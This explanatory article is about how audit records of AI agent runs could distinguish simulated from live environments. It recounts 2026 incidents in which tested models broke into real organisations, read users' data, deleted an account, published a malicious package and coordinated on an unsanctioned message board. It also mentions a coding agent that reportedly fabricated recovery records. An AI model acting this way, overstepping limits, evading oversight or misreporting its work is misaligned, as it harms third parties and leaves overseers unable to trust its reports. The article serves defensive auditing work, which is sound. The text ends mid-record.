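# Sandboxed and live runs of AI agents: how audit records should tell simulated actions from real ones

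## Sandboxed, simulated and live runs, and what an audit record is

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. Developers usually test an agent on stand-ins for the systems it will later operate, then connect it to the real systems through much the same tools. Anyone reading a log of the agent's actions needs to know whether it was acting on stand-ins or real systems, but often the log does not record this.

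Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service, and the agent's log holds this line:

```
2026-10-07 09:14:22  tool=process_refund  amount=34000  currency=usd  status=succeeded
```

The amount is in cents, so the line could mean that a customer got $340 back on her card. The line would be identical if the tool had called a stand-in that returns "succeeded" for every well-formed request, and then she would have received nothing.

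Stripe's *The Refund object*, a page of the payment company's developer documentation, lists 26 fields for a refund, including the amount, currency, original charge and status. None states whether the refund was live or a test, although a developer could add that to the free-form metadata field. According to Stripe's *API Reference*, the key that authenticates a request determines whether it runs in live mode or in a sandbox. Stripe's *API keys* explains that secret keys for the sandbox begin with "sk_test_" and live ones with "sk_live_". With a test key, the card networks process no payment and the service returns simulated objects. A careful engineer keeps secret keys out of logs, so the log omits the part of the request that shows whether a $340 refund was real.

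A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first instruction to the last action. A tool call is a request the agent sends to a tool during the run, with values it has filled in, such as a sum and a currency. The transcript is the stored text of the run, made up of its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

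That distinction catches an agent that reports a success it did not have. It does not help with the refund line, because the database may itself be a stand-in. The guide includes a specimen refund task in which one automatic check looks for a refund with the status "processed" and another looks for a call to a refund tool for an amount of at most 100. Both checks would come out the same in an imitation shop as in a real one. (The $340 refund would fail the second in either.)

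### A boundary and what lies inside it

A sandbox is a technical boundary around software, while a simulation is a run in which the systems, people or data that the agent acts on are stand-ins. People often use the two terms interchangeably. NIST's *Sandbox*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gathers several definitions from security standards, all of which concern what software may reach. One describes a controlled execution environment that keeps software away from every system resource except those it is authorized to use. None of the definitions requires the authorized resources to be fake.

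A sandboxed refund agent can still send real money. Suppose an engineer runs the agent in a locked-down container with no access to the host's files, limits its network traffic to the payment service's address, and gives it a live key. The sandbox works as designed and the agent never leaves it, but the customer receives $340 because the agent was allowed to reach the payment service. The reverse arrangement is just as easy to build. On a laptop with an open internet connection, a developer replaces the payment service with a few lines of code that always return "succeeded", but leaves the agent's email tool unchanged. The refund tool can't move any money, but a real customer may still get an email promising her $340.

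Stripe's own usage adds to the confusion, because its "sandbox" supplies stand-in contents as well as isolation. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, a taxonomy of test environments that appeared in June 2026, stretch the word further still. They define an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. The environment may be "simulated, emulated, virtualized, or supervised in the real world". They write it as a tuple:

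S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

U is the system under test, E is the model of its environment, and B is the boundary. C is the space of inputs and disturbances the tester controls, M is the layer that measures execution, and I is the means of intervening. A is the evidence the tester preserves, and R is the risk that remains. For the shop, U is the agent with its tools, E is the payment service and the customers, and B is the container with its network rule.

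Keeping E and B as separate entries matters most here. With a service like Stripe's, where the key alone selects the mode, an engineer can change E from imitation to real by changing one string. A network rule that admits test requests will also admit live ones, so B stays the same. Singh and colleagues want a definition of "AI sandbox" broad enough to compare driving simulators with field trials, which is reasonable for that purpose. But their term is nearly useless as a label on a log entry, because it covers runs whether or not money moved.

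A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a legal arrangement under which a company tries out a product while a public authority supervises. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe a platform for shared AI experiments that they built with Finnish industrial partners. It has role-based access, approval steps and audit logging, but they say it is not a regulatory sandbox under the EU AI Act. That would require supervision by a competent authority, a formally agreed plan and institutional accountability, none of which software can supply. A company can also take part in a regulatory sandbox with real users and no meaningful technical boundary, and statutes have their own definitions of testing.

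### Runs that are partly real

A live run is one whose actions can change systems or affect people outside the test. Engineers also use several arrangements that fall between a fully live run and a full simulation.

| Kind of run | What is real | What is a stand-in | Who can be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Past customers' requests | Every response to the agent's actions | People in the recordings, through their data |
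| Shadow running beside a live system | Current requests, as they arrive | The effect of the agent's actions; another system serves the customer | Current customers, through their data and through any tool left connected |
| Staging copy | The software, and sometimes a copy of customer data | The payment service, outgoing mail and other outside services | Nobody outside, if the data are invented and every connection leads to a stand-in; real customers, if one live key has come across |
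| Supervised pilot | The systems, the users and the money | Nothing | The users in the pilot and anyone they deal with |

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to bring new versions of a robot's skill modules into service, defines shadow running precisely. The candidate version receives the same live inputs as the version in charge, and software compares their outputs, but the candidate has no control over the robot. In an experiment with six rounds of upgrades and 15 random seeds, the shadow stage revealed 40% of upgrade regressions invisible to sandbox evaluation alone. This is some evidence that a shadow stage finds faults that an isolated test misses. But the robot was a physics simulation, so the "live" inputs were simulated too, and a log from this experiment could be labelled "shadow" even though the whole run was simulated.

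Shadow running has another problem when an agent works over many steps. If the shadow agent requests a refund, no refund is issued, but the agent still needs a reply before it can continue. The surrounding software has to invent a reply or end the run. If it invents one confirming the refund, the agent proceeds as if the customer has her money back, while the real customer is still waiting. From that point the run is a simulation, even though it began on real inputs. Replay has the same problem, usually sooner, because a recording contains no replies to requests that weren't made in the original run.

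Staging copies can have the opposite problem, where a run meant to be simulated takes real actions. Singh and colleagues note that once a test uses production interfaces, a host credential can let an action reach outside the modelled task, even though the system being controlled is simulated. Their examples are robots and industrial plant. In the shop's case, if someone copies the live payment key into a staging copy of the whole website, a run there is live whatever the server is called, even though the customers and mail server are imitations.

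In a supervised pilot everything is real, but a person may review a call before it takes effect. Stripe lets a business tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and its default rules for such keys require a reviewer to approve refunds and other sensitive actions before they take effect. A log entry that the business's software writes when the agent makes the call may therefore describe a refund that the reviewer later refuses. A reader of the log needs to know whether the run was live and, separately, whether a control stopped the action or only logged it.

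### Intended, stated and actual environment

The intended environment is what the operators meant the run to be able to reach. The stated environment is what they told the agent about where it was running. The actual environment is what the run could in fact reach. In a well-run test of the refund agent, all three agree. The operators want the payment service in test mode, the instructions mention a test account, and the key is a test key. If someone then pastes a live key into the settings file, the intended and stated environments stay the same, but the actual environment now includes customers' cards.

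This has also happened when more was at stake than a refund. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which the company's prompts told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about.

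A run is mislabelled when the environment in its record differs from its actual environment. This can happen when the software that writes the record copies the label from a settings file, which gives the intended environment, or from the agent's instructions, which give the stated one. Either label is correct as long as nobody makes a mistake, so it will be wrong in just the cases for which someone later consults the record.

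An audit record can label a run correctly even if the agent was told something false about its environment. For example, a tester may tell the agent that a simulated refund is real to see how careful it is with other people's money. The record is accurate if it labels the run as a simulation and includes the instructions as they were given.

A run's actual environment depends on what the run could reach, not on what the agent did. A run that could reach the live payment service is a live run even if the agent issued no refund. The operators did not know at the start that it would end harmlessly, and the next run with the same settings may go differently. The run on the developer's laptop was also live because its email tool worked, although its payment service was an imitation and some of its actions had only simulated effects.

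### Audit records and ordinary logs

An audit record is a structured entry kept so that someone other than the operator can later establish what an agent did and under what authority. That reader was not there, may read the record months later, and may have reasons to doubt the operator's account. An engineer keeps an ordinary log for herself and her colleagues, for example to find out why the refund tool timed out on Tuesday. The log can leave out which key she was using because she already knows.

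*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating audit as producing evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders rather than as logging with a compliance tag. It also emphasizes recording the authority behind an action. A person may delegate to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, which calls the tool, and existing authorization systems tend to keep only the last caller. An auditor looking into the $340 needs the whole chain. The same entry should record the environment, because permission to issue test refunds is not permission to pay out money, and an auditor who doesn't know the environment can't tell whether the agent stayed within what the shop had allowed.

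Tallam also asks that each record be complete and tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. Both properties are useful, but neither solves the problem of the refund line. If the record gave the wrong environment when it was written, making it tamper-evident only preserves that error.

The platform that Waseem and colleagues built is a harmless example of an audit trail that looks sound but records allocations of hardware that does not exist. Users request graphics processors, administrators approve the requests, and the system stores the requests, approvals and allocations. The approvals are real, but the prototype only simulates the processors. Waseem and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that simulated governance can validate a workflow's logic but not its enforcement. An outside auditor who had the approval trail without their paper could well believe that someone had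 received the processors.

### Two ways to misread a run

When someone mistakes a live run for a simulated one, nobody looks for its real effects. If the shop's finance team takes a real refund for a test, it does not reconcile the refund, and nobody asks whether the customer was owed the money. In a security test, the harm can be much greater and last longer. The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic found in late July 2026 dated from April, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. An agent can also make this mistake during a run and treat other people's systems as part of an exercise.

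The opposite error, reading a simulated run as live, is sometimes less harmful, as when an investigator spends a week on a breach that never took place. But a customer may also go without her $340 because the shop's records show it as paid. And a developer who counts ten thousand simulated refunds as real ones gives the agent a false track record. The shop may then raise the limit on what the agent can pay out on its own. Any harm from that would come later, in a live run, and would be hard to trace back to how the simulated runs were labeled.

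No single default for an unlabelled run guards against both mistaking a live run for a simulated one and mistaking a simulated run for a live one. Someone searching for harm should presume that the run was live until there is evidence against it, since being wrong would only waste some checking. The run should be presumed simulated when it is cited as proof that the agent is fit for service.

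## How live runs came to be treated as simulations in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three AI companies and a British government institute learned that agents under test had attacked real organisations. In most of these tests, the operators believed the agent was confined to a simulated network and had told it so. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in on July 16, according to Fortune (2026), and the following Tuesday OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. That announcement led Anthropic to begin searching its old test transcripts two days later, and it found three incidents within a day. Anthropic's testing partner then discovered that models belonging to its other customers had attacked one of the same targets.

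### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) covers seven runs in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All seven were capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the agent must break into a target to find a planted secret, the flag. Irregular, which tests models for several large laboratories, built the tasks. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released versions.

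Every run was intended to take place on a private network of machines belonging to invented companies, cut off from the internet. The stated environment matched this, but every run could reach the open internet. Anthropic's prompts did not list which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each.

The earliest run, in January, used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved partway through training. The model accidentally broke its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the task unsolvable. It noticed this and tried to end the run with a command. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software around the test, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It then looked for the target elsewhere, got onto the internet,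 and broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated third party. There it took administrator access, collected more credentials, weakened the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. The run stopped only when the model had used up its budget of tokens, the units in which developers measure a model's text. Anthropic did not find this run until August, although repeated attempts to abandon a task are easy to search for in a transcript.

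Anthropic has not published a date for each of the other incidents, but the earliest go back to April. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. Its task was to find the name of a user of a chat application at an invented firm. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model worked on the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then searched for anything else the firm might own and found a real company with a nearly identical name, whose live application it could reach. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted a user account. It stopped when the application's servers no longer responded. Across the four runs, the model also took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's July report called this the most serious impact it had found.

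The Opus 4.7 runs show how one mislabelled run can mislead the next. The model found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" among the real company's users; "ctf" usually stands for capture-the-flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. If so, earlier intrusions had made a real database look more like part of an exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its invented target through PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It had internet access from about its 30th action, through credentials it found in the task. It spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed, which included failed attempts to obtain money. At around action 1,400 of 1,881, it published a malicious package, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems took it down. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security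 companies that install new packages in isolation to look for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The run ended when the session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package.

The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic considers roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capability. The model reached its targets through a gateway, and the targets were connected to the internet. Midway through the run, the test environment shut down the target machine because someone had set the machine to run for only 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, ended up on the public internet, and concluded after some experiments that it was in a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into systems belonging to unrelated third parties, downloading files from one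 of them and leaving a script to control it remotely. Eventually it recognized a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

In July Anthropic presented that ending as grounds for cautious optimism. When its researchers later reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. The model might still have stopped after that, but Anthropic was at least somewhat lucky that it stopped when it did.

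### Why the environment differed from the prompt

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the open connection, and the models reached the internet in different ways. The container in the Opus 4.7 runs had a direct connection, Mythos 5 used credentials it found in the task, and the research model reached it through its targets, as the early Opus 4.6 had done in January. Testing only whether the agent's own machine could reach the internet might therefore have revealed no problem in the research model's case.

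The company name is a separate cause, and it accounts for only some of the harm. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the evaluator Irregular explains that its engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but the real domain was obscure and they missed it. The instructions gave the model both the target's name and the internal addresses where it would find the target, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside. The clash of names explains why a few runs fixed on this company, but it does not explain the package that Mythos 5 published or the attacks on third parties by the research model and the early Opus 4.6. Because a name that is free when an engineer writes a test may be registered by the time the test runs, Irregular proposes to recheck names before every run.

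The third cause concerns the arrangement between the two companies. Anthropic's July report attributes the open connection to a "misconfiguration" in some places and to a "misunderstanding" with its partner in others. A misconfigured system differs from what its owner wanted, whereas a misunderstanding can occur even when each side has the system it meant to have. Irregular's account does not settle which it was. It describes the access as unintended, but also argues that controlled internet access is at times critical for a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. An evaluator that runs some tests with a connection and others without needs to agree with each customer on which tests will have one.

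Irregular's first listed lesson is to create a clearer process for documenting each test's setup, assumptions and parameters with its customers, which suggests that Irregular and Anthropic had no adequate document. The speed of the work probably made documentation harder, since Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and returns results in 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic supplied the prompt, which described the environment, but Irregular built the actual environment, so a record that Anthropic's staff based on the prompt would have been wrong.

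Broken or exhausted tasks contributed to the problem. The early Opus 4.6 and the research model had both lost their targets before they went outside the test environment, and Opus 4.7 had failed to find the flag on its own. To test the effect, Anthropic reran the research model with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty. In reruns that started shortly after the target shut down, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. Allowing it to end the task might well have prevented that incident, even with the connection open.

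It is harder to judge how much a better prompt would have helped. Anthropic suggested in July that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Its later experiments with Mythos 5 only partly support this. A reminder about scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In a run of nearly 1,900 actions, the opening prompt is much further back than that. Anthropic also came to place more blame on the models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' own conduct, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and that a bias towards carrying on had affected how they interpreted signs that the internet was real.

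### Other laboratories at the same evaluator

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on July 29, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the environment was again intended and stated to be a simulation without internet access, but actually included the public internet. The fictional target's name again matched a real domain. An OpenAI model exploited a weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. By August 4, Irregular had identified no effects beyond that site's own data, although its audit was still under way.

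Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on August 7 that models from Meta, as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI, had compromised outside organisations during tests at Irregular. Irregular said in a statement to Semafor that no model had escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, and that no issues remained open.

Irregular goes further in its postmortem, maintaining that every disclosure after July 30 refers to the same underlying issue, that these are "not materially separate incidents", and that the issue traces to a single test scenario. This is plausible for the attacks on the shared domain, because different companies' models ran the same test and a few of them made the same mistake. But Anthropic reports that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario, and that the January run came from another challenge. The open connection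 may be one issue that covers all of these incidents, but it did not arise in only one scenario. The domain name would not account for the malicious package or the attacks on unrelated third parties.

Critics also objected that Irregular would not say how many customers were affected. The security company ImmuniWeb republished an article with a headline saying Irregular would not reveal whether more laboratories were hit. Irregular's postmortem refers to "a few of our customers" and "a handful of cases" but gives no total for either. It does give an incident rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic alone had disclosed six runs by July 30, so the rate implies that Irregular had carried out more than 60,000 such simulations.

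Irregular has a fair reason not to name its customers before they make their own disclosures, and it says it timed its postmortem to follow them. But it could have published a total without naming anyone. The missing number affects more than the organisations under attack, because any laboratory that used these tests may still have live runs filed as simulated, and outsiders cannot tell how many.

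An independent investigation could settle some of this. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, that gives METR access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by mid-November 2026, but two of its other publications on Anthropic are easy to mistake for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. METR's November 5 report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate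 from the investigation of the hacking incidents. Irregular has promised a whitepaper on how to run such tests safely.

### The Hugging Face and AI Security Institute cases

At Irregular, the way out was already open when the runs began, whereas in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's agents made one by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in an isolated test environment. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that OpenAI described as "even more capable". Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions against its systems.

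Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their text, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and concentrates on July 7 to 13. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of their findings, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. METR's reconstruction is that the agents were trying to find out how their test's scoring program worked, whereas early press reports held that they wanted to steal the answers. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed,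 which makes it hard to reconstruct such an event from transcripts alone.

The intended environment here was isolated, and so was the actual one until the agents got out. From then on the same runs were live, so a label written at the start would have become wrong partway through. It seems better to let the label change during a run and to record when it changed. Counting the runs as live from the beginning, because the flaw existed all along, would make the label useless, since few sandboxes are free of unknown flaws and nearly all of them would count as live.

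The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. The targets were simulated networks, and the agents had internet access so that they could fetch their own tools. The prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. But according to Out-Law, AISI's technical report acknowledges that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

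AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs between July 25 and 28. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that they occurred in 10 of the runs, and attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which Mythos 5 used false identities to press a real developer to approve malicious code. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. In the other, it exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, though the setup did not work and OpenAI reports no sign that any real system contacted it. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), states that the attempts failed and that no real-world harm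 resulted as far as the institute knows.

AISI knew that the internet was real and nobody had told its agents otherwise, whereas Anthropic had mislabelled its environment. But AISI had not specified which actions it authorized on the live part of a partly simulated run. Anthropic suggested that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. The AISI case is some evidence against this, because AISI did state the scope of the attack and some agents went outside it anyway. It doesn't refute the suggestion, since AISI's instructions had a gap just where the agents misbehaved. Because of that gap, even a correct label such as "simulated targets, live internet" would not have let a later reader determine whether an agent had exceeded its permission.

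### Who noticed, and when

The cases differ a good deal in how soon anyone noticed that a run had gone outside its limits.

| Case | Intended environment | Stated environment | Actual environment | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Isolated network of invented targets | Simulation, no internet | Open internet, through the targets | Anthropic, while assembling transcripts for METR | About seven months, from January to August |
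| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The same | The same | Open internet, by a direct connection | Anthropic, in its July review | Under four months; found July 24 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | The same | Open internet, through credentials in the task | Anthropic, in its July review | Under four months; found July 24 |
| Anthropic's research model | The same | The same | Open internet, through the targets | Anthropic, in its July review | Three to eight weeks, if the June date in the model's reasoning is right |
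| OpenAI model at Irregular | Isolated network of invented targets | Simulation, no internet | Open internet | Irregular | Date of run unpublished; OpenAI heard on July 29 |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Isolated test environment | Unclear | Isolated at first, then live | Hugging Face disclosed it first | Days; disclosed July 16 |
| AISI | Simulated targets, with real internet for tools | Targets named; no explicit rules for internet use | As intended | AISI | At most three days |

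AISI caught its incident faster than the other testers did. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic found its incidents only when it reviewed old transcripts, and its July search missed the January run. PyPI removed the malicious package within the hour, but Anthropic did not learn of the upload until its own review.

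Irregular attributes the delay to the nature of security tests. The agent is supposed to attack things, so its log is full of attacks, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate ones. The few attacks that reached real systems usually came late, after hundreds of turns. This reasonably explains why it is hard to spot a bad run by looking for suspicious behaviour. It is less convincing as an excuse for missing the connection itself, because in a test with no internet access any traffic to a public address is a fault, whatever the agent was doing. The check is harder in a test like AISI's, where some of that traffic is legitimate.

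### Copies and live systems outside security tests

An agent can also go from a copy to the real system without being given a hacking task. AndreyEx's Russian-language report *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment in which Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested how far agents would go with an impossible task. The company asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark belonging to the research organisation Epoch AI. It repeatedly instructed them never to stop or give up.

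On October 20, about 40 of these agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and the benchmark's evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test endpoint it had prepared. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognized the substitution, found the real server and went back to it. After the researchers blocked that direct route, the agents tried others. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not independently confirm this.

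Moving to a copy was a sensible precaution, but an agent that starts on a copy of a website can still reach the original unless someone also closes every route to it. The Mythos 5 run similarly combined an invented target with a real package registry.

Businesses face a similar risk when a coding agent has access to both production, the live version of a service, and a staging copy. AI Incident Database's *Gemini 3.5* lists a case from May 20, 2026, in which a developer asked an agent to fix a login problem. The agent reportedly made sweeping changes beyond that request and altered how the live portal routed its traffic, which took the portal down for 33 minutes. Confusion between staging and production is only one possible explanation. The developer reversed the deployment by hand, and the agent reportedly then fabricated records of a recovery. The account comes from the developer alone.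 If it is accurate, someone who later relied on those records would learn that the outage was real but would get a false history of how it ended.

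## What a record should say about where an agent's actions landed

A single true-or-false field named `simulation` would be the simplest way to label a run in its log, but it could not show when what the run could reach differed from what the operators intended. In most of the 2026 incidents, the operators believed their runs were simulated, so the field would have held "true" while the agents broke into real companies.

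A run can also go from sandboxed to live partway through, as OpenAI's runs did when the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, so a single value for the whole run cannot be right for both parts.

Other runs mix simulated and real systems throughout. In the Mythos 5 run, the target was invented but the package registry was real. On the developer's laptop, the payment service was an imitation but the email tool worked. A single "true" or "false" for the whole run would be wrong about part of it.

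An absent field is also ambiguous. If the shop's test software sets `simulation` to "true" and its live software never writes the field, a log without it comes from a live run. But if an older version of the test software also lacked the field, a log without it could come from either kind of run. Many programs treat a missing true-or-false value as "false", so they would add unlabelled test refunds to the agent's record of real ones without warning.

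### Facts about the run

A better record opens with an entry about the whole run. Software writes this entry before the agent's first action, and for the refund agent it should contain seven facts.

| Fact | Value in a well-run test | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended environment | Simulated | The author of the test plan |
| Stated environment | Simulated, with a copy of the instructions | The software that sends the instructions |
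| Actual environment | Unknown until someone checks, then simulated | A checker independent of the agent and the test plan |
| Isolation | Container with no access to the host's files | The software that starts the container |
| Network policy | Payment service's address only | The firewall, from the rules in force |
| Credential type | Test | The program that attaches the key to requests |
| Configuration hash | A string of letters and digits | The software that launches the run |

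A configuration hash is a short fingerprint computed from the settings file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so two runs with the same hash used the same settings. But engineers usually keep secret keys out of settings files, so someone could swap the shop's test key for a live one without changing the hash. The record therefore needs a separate field for the credential type. The program that attaches the key can read its prefix and record "test" or "production" without exposing the secret. A run with several credentials needs a value for each, because it may use a test payment key and a live email password.

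The recorded network policy has to cover every machine in the test. In the Opus 4.7 runs, a record of the firewall rules for the agent's container would have shown from the first minute that the environment differed from the intended one. But a record of only the agent's container could have missed the research model's route through its targets. A list of the credentials issued to the agent would also have omitted those Mythos 5 found in the task, unless someone had searched the task's files first.

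Software can compare these fields before the agent starts and block the run if the intended environment is a simulation but the key is for production. A stricter rule would block any run whose actual environment is unknown. That seems justified for a security test with the model's safeguards switched off, but it would be a nuisance for a developer trying out a refund form.

### Facts about each action

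The run's opening entry shows what the agent could have affected. To find out what it did affect, a reader also needs to know each action's target, whether that target was real, and the action's confirmed effect.

The target's address does not show whether the target was real if the key alone selects test or live mode, as at Stripe. In a shadow run, the software around the agent makes up the payment service's reply, so the entry should name that software as the target.

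A confirmed effect is different from the tool's reply. The tool may reply "succeeded", but the effect is that $340 left the shop's account, and the evidence for it is a settlement report or bank statement that may arrive days later. Reading data can also count as an effect. When Opus 4.7 read real users' chat histories, it changed nothing on the server, but those users lost their privacy.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. This arrangement suits this field because the service's record describes the request as the service received it, whatever the agent reported. In the shop's case, the payment service would record the effect, and an auditor could compare that record with the agent's entry.

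Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design does not help if a service refuses to record what happened. A stand-in service is a different problem, because it can issue a normal-looking record of a refund that moved no money. An auditor can therefore rely on a confirmed effect only after establishing that the target was real. The example action record in Kühlewind and Birkholz has a target, `calendar.service`, and an operation, `create_event`, but no field to distinguish a real calendar from a copy.

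### Unknown values, writers and corrections

Every field should accept "unknown" as a value, to show that the writer had no answer. A missing field doesn't show this, because the software may just have been too old to include it. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly hold that when no evidence is available about the environment that produced a record, the record can include that fact.

An operator could abuse this by writing "unknown" everywhere, since it takes no effort and is hard to prove false. The people who use the records can discourage this by being strict about which runs they count. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, admit a run to their published results only if it has, among other things, a complete trace, a declared source for its actions and a final outcome. They also exclude any run marked as using fixtures, which are prepared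 data for checking that software works. Their release admitted 930 rows of results and excluded 1,184, and their software records the reason for each rejection. The shop could apply the same rule to its agent's track record and leave out every refund whose target might have been a stand-in. An investigator looking for harm would instead start with the unknown runs.

A record should also name the writer of each field. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for AI agents, has a `recording_component` field that identifies the program that wrote an entry, and requires it when that program is not the agent itself. Sharif argues that an independent recorder provides stronger evidence because it has no incentive to omit or alter anything. This is reasonable for the agent's requests, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can observe directly. But a gateway that copies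 the environment from a settings file records only what the operator intended. The record should therefore name as a field's writer whoever determined its value, even if another program saved it.

Corrections should go in new entries that leave the old ones unchanged. Until August, Anthropic believed its January run was a simulation, so nobody looked for the damage. If someone had then overwritten the label, the record would no longer show what the company had believed for those seven months. A correction should also include when it was written and when the corrected value began to apply.

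Sharif's format makes overwriting detectable by chaining the entries together. Each one contains a hash of the entry before it:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

Each entry stores a hash, or fingerprint, of the previous entry. JCS puts the previous entry into a standard form, and SHA-256 computes the hash, which is written in hexadecimal. If someone changes "simulated" to "live" in the first entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the second. A person who controlled the whole log could recompute every later hash, so Sharif recommends storing a final hash of the session in a separate system.

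The format is less suited to late corrections. None of its seven action types is a correction. A `lifecycle` entry for a `configuration_change` would fit an operator switching the refund agent from a test key to a live one at a known moment, but not a label that was wrong all along. A session also normally ends with a closing entry, so a correction made in August has no obvious place in a session that closed in January. The original entry may be gone by then, since Sharif's recommended minimum for keeping records is six months for systems outside the EU's high-risk category.

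### A sample record

Suppose the refund from the shop's log came from a staging copy of its website, and someone had put a live key there by mistake. The refund tool loads the key itself and does not report its type. In this sample each pair in square brackets gives a value and then its writer:

```
{"entry": 1, "written": "2026-10-07T09:10:03Z", "run": "r-142", "type": "run_start",
  "intended_environment": ["simulated", "test plan"],
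  "stated_environment":   ["simulated", "prompt store"],
  "actual_environment":   ["unknown", "launcher"],
  "isolation":            ["container", "launcher"],
  "network_policy":       ["payment service only", "firewall"],
  "credential_type":      ["unknown", "launcher"],
  "config_hash":          ["sha256:5e1c0b...", "launcher"]}

{"entry": 2, "written": "2026-10-07T09:14:22Z", "run": "r-142", "type": "action",
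  "tool": "process_refund", "amount": 34000, "currency": "usd", "reply": "succeeded",
  "target":               ["payment service", "gateway"],
  "target_real":          ["unknown", "gateway"],
  "confirmed_effect":     ["unknown", "gateway"]}

{"entry": 3, "written": "2026-10-09T11:30:00Z", "run": "r-142", "type": "correction",
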